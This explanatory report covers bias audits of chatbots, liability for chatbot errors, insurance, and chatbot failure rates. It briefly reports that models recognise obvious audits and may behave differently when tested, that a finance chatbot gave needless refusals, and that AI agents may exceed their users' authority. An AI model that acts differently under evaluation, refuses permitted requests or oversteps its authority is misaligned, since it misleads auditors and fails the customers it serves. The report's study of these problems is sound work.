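*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI audit of ChatGPT that used about 1.1 million English prompts from subscribers, sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a CV. Six OpenAI models answered opening messages as if the user had a different name, and another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers.

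One user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects in the answer depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", this difference disappeared. That such a small change in wording can affect the result is a good reason to test many requests.

A woman may get education projects and a man engineering projects by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse pairs, in which the woman got engineering. The resulting net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs overall. Story-writing had the highest rates, above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of answers.

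ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. Ten million chats would therefore include about 1.5 million with a name, and if 0.1% of those contained a stereotyped answer, there would be about 1,500 such answers. Outsiders can copy the method but can't check these results, because the users' messages are private and OpenAI was testing its own product.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found much larger gaps when they asked models for advice about other people. They wrote 42 requests, inserted 40 names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and repeated each combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers from GPT-4. Some requests asked what first offer to make to a named seller:

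| Information in the request | Bicycle, Black-associated names | Bicycle, white-associated names | House, Black-associated names | House, white-associated names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $74 | $154 | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| Description | $338 | $342 | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| Description and estimated value | $394 | $394 | $449,412 | $449,675 |

When the prompt gave no facts about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering white sellers about twice as much. Adding an estimated value to the prompt removed the gap. For houses, adding a description without a value widened the gap, and in some answers GPT-4 wrote that it assumed the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

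Black women's names had the worst results in most scenarios, but GPT-4 favoured Black basketball players and suggested slightly higher starting salaries for Black software developers when the prompt gave no other details about them. Adding a relevant number to the prompt did not always reduce bias. When the prompt included a city council candidate's campaign funds, GPT-4 put the chances of winning at 45% for Black-associated names and 52% for white-associated ones, although it had rated them equally without that figure.

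The bicycle result is fairly reassuring for shops, because a chatbot that has the actual price or refund rule in its input should be less likely to guess from a customer's name. The risk is greater when the shop lets the model decide something, such as a goodwill discount.

A chatbot can also pick up identity from grammar. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five models on tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and in standard American English. The tweets in a pair might differ only in whether they used "they be feelin too real" or "they feel too real". The models had to choose a job for the writer, or decide a hypothetical trial in which the text was the only evidence.

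The language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They convicted these speakers in 68.7% of trials, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard English, and chose the death penalty for murder in 27.7% of cases, compared with 22.8%. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave top adjectives that were all positive, such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". But the adjectives it linked most strongly to the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive". A company that tests a model only by asking it directly about Black people would therefore miss this bias.

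### A live shopping chatbot and newer models

Audits of chatbots that customers already use are rare. The clearest example is *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), in which Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by typing 720 prompts into the company's app by hand. They took their questions from examples Amazon had published and used software to rewrite them in five dialects and add typing mistakes.

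Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. Much of the difficulty came from questions that left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question about a product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the question left it out, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%). It searched for other jackets instead of answering, probably because the question looked like a search phrase.

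Some of these prompts were variants of the same question, such as versions with and without punctuation, so the 69% is only a rough estimate. But the gap is far too large to dismiss. No single answer was offensive, and a customer who got a list of jackets would probably have blamed the search function. The researchers think training Rufus on such grammar could greatly improve its service.

A test closer to a bank's customer service found much smaller differences between groups. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite 1,000 real complaints from the CFPB's public database, each in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

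Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as style. Two versions of the same complaint still led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, depending on the system. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the group averages. Priest did not vary race or test a live service.

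Several other audits from 2026 found little or no racial bias in decisions. Young and Matthews gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied race and sex, either openly or through names. Their larger study made 1,386 comparisons, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, about 69 would look significant by chance at a 5% threshold. The pain ratings were practically equal, but in their smaller study they could not rule out differences of about 20 points in decisions to prescribe opioids. The choice of model mattered far more, since the same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model.

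In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. According to Young and Matthews, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Appearing first in a list helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference did.

Bias is easier to find when the name is the only information a model has. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, more associated with white people and less stereotypically male. Race had the smallest effect of the four.

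The gaps seem to have shrunk on some tasks. The best evidence comes from giving different models the same requests. OpenAI's newer models produced fewer stereotypes in stories than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the audit by Salinas and colleagues, the gap for a bicycle with no description fell from $80 with GPT-4 to $31 with the later GPT-4o. The results on pain and complaints are weaker evidence that the models improved, because those requests contained detailed facts, which had often reduced the gaps in GPT-4 too.

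Progress on dialect bias is less evident. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) both report that the problem persists. Companies cannot easily use published audits to pick the fairest model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit tools on ten leading models and found that the tools detected bias but generally disagreed about which models were worse.

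### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An audit result fits neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact perfectly. Disparate treatment usually requires intent, as when a bank tells its chatbot to refuse waivers to Black customers. Disparate impact doesn't require intent, but the rule that harms the protected group must lack a sound justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees and the company could not show that it was relevant to the job.

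Salinas and colleagues argue that audits like theirs do not directly show disparate treatment, because the audits measure the effect of a name, which is only a proxy for race, and because it is hard to say what intent means for an algorithm. They acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. A claimant would have a stronger case with a system prompt or an internal email showing that the company wanted the disparity.

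An audit can help to show disparate impact, but in the invented bank example, a court would first ask whether the law covers the decision. Disparate impact rules apply in particular areas, such as employment, credit and housing, so they might not cover a shop's goodwill discount. The claimant would also have to show that the audit's results apply to the chatbot that customers used. A result for GPT-4 alone proves little about a bank that gives the model its own instructions and has employees review refusals.

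The bank would struggle to justify the difference in fee waivers, because the requests were identical and a name has no bearing on whether a fee is fair. Salinas and colleagues imagine a different case, in which a model gives more cautious investment advice to people with names associated with racial minorities. Someone might defend that advice by arguing that these groups have less money on average and are less able to afford a loss.

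Passing the four-fifths rule would not clear the bank either, because under the rule, smaller differences can also count as adverse impact. A company whose chatbot fails an audit has not necessarily broken the law, though it would be unwise to ignore the result.

### Objections to the audits

Names suggest class as well as race. A model may make a low offer to a seller called Lakisha because it associates her name with poverty. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, acknowledges this problem and adds that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. Using more names does not solve the problem if most of the names in a group suggest the same class.

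The customer gets the worse offer whichever assumption caused it, so the audit still reveals a real problem. But the objection limits what an auditor can conclude. "The chatbot offers less to people with these names" is a safer conclusion than "the chatbot offers less to Black people". Testing other signs of race can help, but *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signs of the same group changed models' answers in different ways.

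Critics also object that test prompts are artificial, since a shop's chatbot would not be asked to sentence a murderer based on a tweet. Harvey and colleagues criticize the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The people who translated the tweets into standard English often made them more formal, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words than the translation. Some of the apparent dialect bias may therefore be a reaction to swearing. Swearing is unlikely to explain all of the bias, because Hofmann and colleagues also tested individual features of grammar, and each one evoked negative stereotypes.

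Models may also behave differently in a test. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, so an audit that finds no bias may have missed some. Realistic requests reduce this risk, and both OpenAI's study and the Rufus audit used them. But OpenAI's method changes only the user's name and keeps the message the same, so it cannot detect whether a group gets worse answers because of how its members write. Rewriting the message can test for this, but it may also change the facts. In Priest's study, one AI reviewer judged that 3.3% of a sample of rewritten complaints had changed a fact that could affect the remedy, and another judged that 11.7% had. Excluding the flagged versions hardly reduced the inconsistency in decisions.

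A language model may be a biased judge of another model's answers. When Eloundou and colleagues first told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. They then hid the groups and compared its ratings with those of human raters. GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on the direction of the stereotype in 90% of cases for gender, but in only 42% for comparisons between Hispanic and white names, so OpenAI's low figures for racial stereotypes are less reliable than those for gender. Models from other companies were not substantially better judges. An auditor of a customer-service chatbot can often avoid the problem by counting refunds, waivers or correct answers, as Harvey and colleagues did when they checked each reply against Amazon's product page.

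## Who pays when a chatbot fails

A customer who gets a worse answer from a chatbot because of her name rarely finds out, so she bears the loss. So does someone who believes an invented returns policy and gives up on a refund. Anyone else pays only after somebody notices the failure and complains, and the deployer is usually the first to pay.

### Why the deployer pays first

When a furniture shop's chatbot fails, the customer who bought a lamp has dealt only with the shop, which has her money and can settle the matter with a refund. Courts have also held the company that deployed the chatbot responsible. In the Air Canada dispute and the Hamm case about false medical titles, that company was the only defendant, and it could not avoid responsibility by treating the chatbot as a separate party.

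The shop may still have a claim against its vendor. Suppose the vendor's search software returned an old page, so the chatbot promised a customer sixty days for returns and the shop refunded £900. The shop can ask the vendor for the £900, and the vendor can try to recover it from the model developer. Each claim depends on the contract between the two companies involved.

### Indemnities and liability caps

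How much of the loss the shop can pass on depends largely on two kinds of contract term. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain events. A liability cap limits the total one party can owe the other.

The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 capped each developer's liability at about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Their indemnities mainly covered claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, so they did not cover a chatbot's false statement about a returns period. Many software vendors use similar terms.

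Suppose a shop pays its chatbot vendor £1,000 a month, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or £12,000. If the vendor leaves the chat logs open to the internet and the shop spends £200,000 on lawyers, notices to customers and compensation, the vendor owes no more than the cap. The shop bears at least £188,000, although the vendor made the mistake.

The £900 refund is well below the cap, but to recover it the shop would have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and software vendors seldom promise in their contracts that every answer will be correct. A lawyer would also cost more than £900.

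A large buyer can often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. English courts can also strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, though they are reluctant to do so for a business that could have bargained. The cap does not bind the shop's customers or a regulator, because they never agreed to it. Even a generous indemnity is worth little if the vendor is a start-up that cannot pay.

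Pricing can shift a little of the cost of chatbot failures to the vendor. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, a large vendor of customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. It presumably still charges for a more expensive kind of failure, in which the chatbot invents a policy and the customer believes it.

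### Mobley v. Workday and suing the vendor

Sometimes the injured person can sue the vendor directly. The leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns hiring software rather than a chatbot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. He says every application was rejected, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*.

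The federal law on job discrimination covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his disparate impact claims go ahead. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. In her view, the software was taking part in the decision rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

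The alleged agent is Workday the company, so the theory avoids the problem that a computer program cannot be a legal agent. Its difficulty is that an agent works under someone's control, and employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control because they can reconfigure or disable a feature, override a result or end the contract. The right to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since a homeowner can also dismiss a plumber, who is an independent contractor. The power to override individual results is better evidence.

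Chang would hold vendors liable if their software evaluates candidates, but not if it only stores applications. Under this distinction, vendors of chatbots that act more independently are more likely to be liable. If a landlord writes a rule against housing vouchers and the chatbot repeats it, the vendor can say that it followed an instruction. That defence is much weaker if the vendor's own software decides whom to turn away. But the theory would not help Moffatt, because it depends on discrimination statutes that mention agents.

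No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined the claim. The case also involves about 1.1 billion applications, but accounts differ on what that figure counts. Chang writes that Workday processed them, while Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, writes that employers using its tools rejected them.

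Workday has tried several times to narrow the case. In January 2026 it argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a reading that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin rejected the argument, and Workday asked for permission to appeal at once. On 22 June she ruled that Workday could also face claims under California law from people who lived and applied outside the state, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability to proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

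On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to refuse to certify wider classes, which it says could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

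That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the reports come from people who joined the case after failing to get jobs. The lack of evidence that the AI scored them is a more serious problem. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, her reasoning about agents will remain, but few rejected applicants can afford to sue alone.

A claim against the vendor does not release the employer. Sellers quotes an employment lawyer who says the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, has made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. The agency withdrew its AI hiring guidance in January 2025, as Chang notes, but that did not change the underlying statute.

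In Europe, the GDPR gives people whose data is leaked a second way to claim directly against the vendor. They can seek compensation if the vendor broke its own duties, such as the duty to secure the data, or ignored the deployer's instructions. If the vendor and the deployer are both responsible, a person can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can reclaim the other's share.

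### What the documented cases cost

The table lists money known to have changed hands, or that a court or regulator ordered, and what the companies did afterwards.

| Case | Money | Corrective steps | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, refund advice | C$812.02 | Chatbot later gone from the website, reason unknown | Tribunal decision |
| BMW Toronto, buy-back offer | C$27,162.79 for a car reportedly worth about C$7,000 less | Dealership reinstated the offer | Press reports |
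| Home warranty, promised payout | Company paid after promising $3,000 | None known | Local television report |
| Cursor, login policy | Refunds, total unknown | Fixed the logouts and labelled AI replies | Company statements |
| Hangzhou, promised compensation | None; court dismissed a claim for 9,999 yuan | None ordered | Court and press accounts |
| Aesthetify, false medical titles | No compensation | Order to stop the claims | Judgment, open to appeal |
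| Iruda, private messages | Penalty of 103.3 million won (about $92,900); 100,000 to 400,000 won per claimant, under appeal | Company suspended the chatbot | Regulator's finding and judgment |
| ChatGPT, cache fault and training data | €15 million fine, later annulled | Fixed the bug and added an ownership check | Company report, regulator's and court's decisions |
| McHire, job applications | None known | Disabled the password and fixed both faults | Researchers' report and company admission |
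| Sears Home Services, open databases | None known | Databases taken offline | Researcher's report |
| Harbor Group and PERQ, housing vouchers | Confidential | Two years of reports on voucher denials; new chatbot answers | Settlement without admission |
| MyCity, unlawful advice | No known compensation | City closed the chatbot | Journalists' tests and mayor's statements |

The known payments companies have made over invented policies are small, because a wrong answer usually reaches one customer at a time and the loss is limited to a fare, a repair or part of a car's price. Failures involving data have led to larger sums because one fault can affect hundreds of thousands of people and regulators can impose penalties even when nobody proves a financial loss.

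Per person affected, the order is reversed. Scatter Lab's penalty was only a few cents per person, and the highest award to an Iruda claimant was less than Moffatt's compensation. The evidence that leaked data leads to large penalties is also weak, because the biggest fine no longer stands and the exposures at Sears and McHire have led to no known payment.

These figures leave out unannounced settlements and most of the companies' own costs, such as lawyers, investigations and lost customers. Taxpayers paid to build and run the MyCity chatbot, which the city then abandoned.

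### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It now expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, and it cannot use a contract term to escape its liability to the injured person.

The Directive seems to allow a direct claim against the vendor or the model developer, but not for a lost refund. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. According to its introductory text, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination are not enough by themselves to support a claim. Claims over Moffatt's lost discount, a leaked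 chat log or a refused voucher would therefore need another legal basis.

The Directive could apply if a shop's chatbot recommended a bulb that was too strong for the lamp and the lamp set fire to the customer's curtains. But the introductory text also says that information is not a product, so the vendor could argue that the harm came from the content of an answer and not from defective software. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

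Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. This is normally the vendor, but it can be a shop that built its own chatbot. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

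Cursor's "Sam" and BMW Toronto's "Quinn" would have needed a clear label if they had operated in the EU under this rule. The label does not determine who pays for a wrong answer, and it may help the company if it makes reliance harder to prove, as Sookman suggested.

### American laws against blaming the AI

Several US states have passed laws that limit defendants' ability to blame AI. Under Utah's 2024 law, a company accused of breaking certain consumer laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday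 Claims* (Mills, 2026).

These laws remove one defense but do not make a business automatically liable. Under California's AB 316, a customer still has to prove her case, and a shop can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that the answer did not cause the loss, or that its vendor was at fault.

Stockbrokers face stricter supervision from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that generative AI can misstate rules, policies and client data, and that AI agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a broker uses, so a broker must supervise a chatbot's messages to customers as it would an employee's, even if it hires a vendor. The report created no new penalty, but brokers will find it harder to claim later that the risk was unknown.

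### The right to reach a person

From 1 January 2027, a new law will let customers of large companies in California bypass the chatbot. The governor signed the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), on 28 September. It applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States.

During business hours, a customer must be able to ask for a human agent with a simple command or menu choice. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes, or give her an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. It may not present a chatbot as a human, and it must disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

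A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000, so the fines would matter to a company of this size only if prosecutors counted many violations. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who waits two hours gets nothing under it. A company that follows "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" meets the good-faith test. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are exempt for some or all of their communications, and companies do not have to provide an agent for free services.

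Reaching a person does not guarantee a full answer either, as Moffatt's phone call to Air Canada showed.

On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules for automated customer service, which would also cover old telephone menus. According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a company would have to identify the machine at the start of a conversation. If the company offered no route to a person, the city would presume a violation unless the company proved otherwise. A single step such as "Press 0" should put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When no one is available, the company could offer an alternative, such as a callback.

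The proposal would also make it a deceptive trade practice for a company to promise help and then repeatedly send people to useless menus, or give them irrelevant or erroneous information. It is unclear from published summaries whether a single invented policy would be enough. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) quotes a briefing in which Commissioner Samuel Levine accused companies of using technology to "stymie refunds".

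Companies would have to count how many people came back to the automated system within 72 hours, according to a summary on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly. This is useful because a chatbot can appear successful when customers give up. But according to the summary, the required logs would not show whether an employee then solved the problem.

### Insurance for a chatbot's mistakes

A deployer that cannot recover its loss from a vendor may turn to an insurer. A small refund is not worth insuring, since under most business policies the policyholder pays the first few thousand dollars of each claim. Insurance matters more for a data leak or a false answer given to thousands of customers.

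Ordinary insurance policies cover different types of harm. General liability insurance covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation, so it would not normally pay for a lost refund. Professional liability insurance can cover a customer's financial loss from careless advice. Cyber insurance commonly covers investigating a leak and notifying the people affected, though many countries restrict insurance against regulators' fines.

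Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any actual or alleged use of AI, for other policies, including professional liability. A shop with that exclusion could lose its cover for claims about a store policy its chatbot invented. It might also have to argue over whether the exclusion applies to a leak from an open database of chat logs, because the language model didn't cause the leak but the data came from an AI system.

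Specialist insurance is filling part of this gap. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for AI errors in 2025 through insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Armilla assesses the system first, and the policy can pay legal costs and damages if the system later performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If accuracy stayed at 95%, the deployer might have to bear any losses from wrong answers, because that error rate was expected. The German insurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018.

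Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. Fires rarely hit thousands of shops at once, but because many shops rent the same few models, a faulty update could produce false answers at all of them on the same day.

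### Should the deployer bear the whole loss?

A customer misled by a chatbot has a strong case for claiming her full loss from the company that deployed it. She can't tell whether the search software, the model or an outdated page caused the false answer, and she shouldn't have to sue three companies to find out. The deployer chose the chatbot, saves money by using it and is best placed to test its answers. Having to pay for every mistake would also give it a reason to demand better software from its vendor.

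The argument for making deployers pay is weaker when the fault lies in software that many of them share. When WotNot left its clients' files open, only WotNot could have fixed the storage, and it could have protected every client with one change. A small shop also has little chance of negotiating with a large model developer. If a vendor's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, it has less reason to spend money on security.

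Businesses object that stricter duties raise prices. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1609 would impose "massive costs" and affect the quality and price of customer service. The legislature amended the bill several months later, so the objection may not apply to the final law. Higher prices also do not justify leaving the loss with the few customers the chatbot misinformed, because a company can spread the cost across all its customers.

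It makes more sense for the deployer to pay the customer in full and then recover a share from any vendor whose mistake caused the loss. The GDPR already allows this for personal data. For an invented policy, the deployer's claim depends on its contract with the vendor, and a small shop that accepted standard terms will usually bear the loss alone.

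## How often chatbots fail and what reduces it

There is no reliable estimate of how often deployed chatbots fail. Courts, journalists and researchers have recorded failures, but almost nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations the chatbots have had. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether thirty failures, for example, are an alarming share of conversations or a negligible one.

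### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's automated monitor reached 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports. Both collections cover every kind of AI, not only chatbots. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database does not show that AI became more dangerous, because use may also have grown. If AI use doubled from 2024 to 2025, incidents per use fell by about 22%.

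Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of reported incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of failures. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries described two cases, while the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of them summarised many conversations.

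Reporting is uneven too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database receives only a small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost all from English-language sources. It also notes that the media favour surprising or controversial cases, so a chatbot that swears is more likely to be covered than one that gets a returns period wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that press coverage may decline as AI becomes routine, so the number of recorded incidents could fall even while failures increase.

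Few companies have to report a chatbot's mistakes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's reporting duties for AI incidents cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and the American state laws cover only catastrophic events and serious security failures at a handful of developers. These rules would not normally cover a shop's returns chatbot, though data protection law may require the shop to report a leak.

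The databases are still good evidence that a type of failure can happen, and they give a minimum for how often it has happened. The shop cannot use them to estimate, even roughly, how often its chatbot will give a false answer.

### Error rates in live services

The most detailed figures for a deployed chatbot come from a South Korean field test of a service that answered financial questions from retrieved documents, described in *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 (42%) as errors, including answers that were based on outdated documents or only needed trimming. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the other flagged answers contained hallucinations at the same rate, about 22% of all the answers did.

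In 73 of the 224 cases the chatbot added an invented detail, and in 65 it answered although the documents did not contain the answer. Another 22 involved wrong numbers. Eleven were needless refusals, which most people would not call hallucinations. Cho and colleagues do not name the model, say when the test took place or explain how the assessors chose the answers. If the assessors picked difficult conversations, 22% is too high for the service as a whole. The figure also does not apply to chatbots in general.

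The British government's chatbot has a better record. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), published two months before the chatbot launched in the GOV.UK app, reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors accepted an answer only if it met every standard for published government content, so the remaining 10% were not all false statements. Many of the answers they rejected had dealt with part of the question correctly.

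Accuracy also depends on the subject. Tax Adviser, a British professional magazine, reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group put a smaller set of tax questions to the chatbot and found it less than 90% reliable. The chatbot answered that someone with a £33,000 pension would not have to repay their winter fuel payment. But the rule depends on total taxable income, so a pensioner who also rents out a flat might have to repay. The chatbot pointed to the guidance later in its answer, so a reader who stopped early would miss it.

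Customer surveys do not show how often chatbots fail. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit. Qualtrics sells customer-survey software, and the "failure rate" in its headline measures people's impressions, so a customer who believed an invented policy and left satisfied would count as a success.

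### Testing a chatbot against a written policy

In laboratory tests, the total number of attempts is known, so researchers can calculate a failure rate. The best-known test for customer service is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which is set in an imaginary shop and airline. The chatbot receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records, and another language model plays the customer.

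In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer's instructions are to choose whichever saves more money if she can't do both, and to find out both amounts. The chatbot passes if the final database shows only the bottle's return and its messages contain both figures, $54.04 and $41.64.

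This scoring is fast and objective, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could pass even if it processed the return without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids. It could also pass after telling her about a sixty-day returns period that does not exist, because the test checks only that the required figures appear.

A company also needs to know whether the chatbot will succeed every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a consistency score, pass^k, the chance that the chatbot succeeds in all of k tries at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the score for that task is:

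pass^k = (number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k runs from all n)

If a chatbot succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, 126 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so its score for four tries is 60%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

In a 2024 test, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single try. Its rate of completing the same shop task on all eight of eight tries was below 25%.

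Models have improved greatly since then. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86% of shop tasks, 70% of airline tasks and 98% of telecom tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Several generations of models have followed, so the best chatbots of late 2026 probably do better. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tau2-bench tasks require the chatbot to refuse, and that the telecom tasks require the customer to carry out some steps. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also checks whether a chatbot took a forbidden action, changed records it should have left alone or disclosed information without an identity check.

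A chatbot can fail a test task without making a mistake. In November 2025, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.5 helped a simulated passenger whose cheap ticket could not be changed. The airline's policy allowed cabin upgrades, and it allowed flight changes in the better cabin, so the model upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight. The test's designers had not anticipated this solution, so it counted as a failure. A real airline might consider it good service or a loophole.

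The simulated customers are a more serious weakness. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that they tend to be too cooperative, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them unreliable stand-ins for real users. Real customers leave out their order numbers, change their minds and sometimes spend an hour arguing for a discount, so a chatbot that scores well on such a test may not do as well in a live service.

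### Rare errors and large numbers

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers correctly 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of eight correct answers in a row is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. In a million answers, the shop should expect 10,000 wrong ones.

The first figure assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. The second figure doesn't depend on that assumption. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries at tau-bench's shop tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight tries at a task only about 2% of the time. Its actual score was far higher because it handled some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly.

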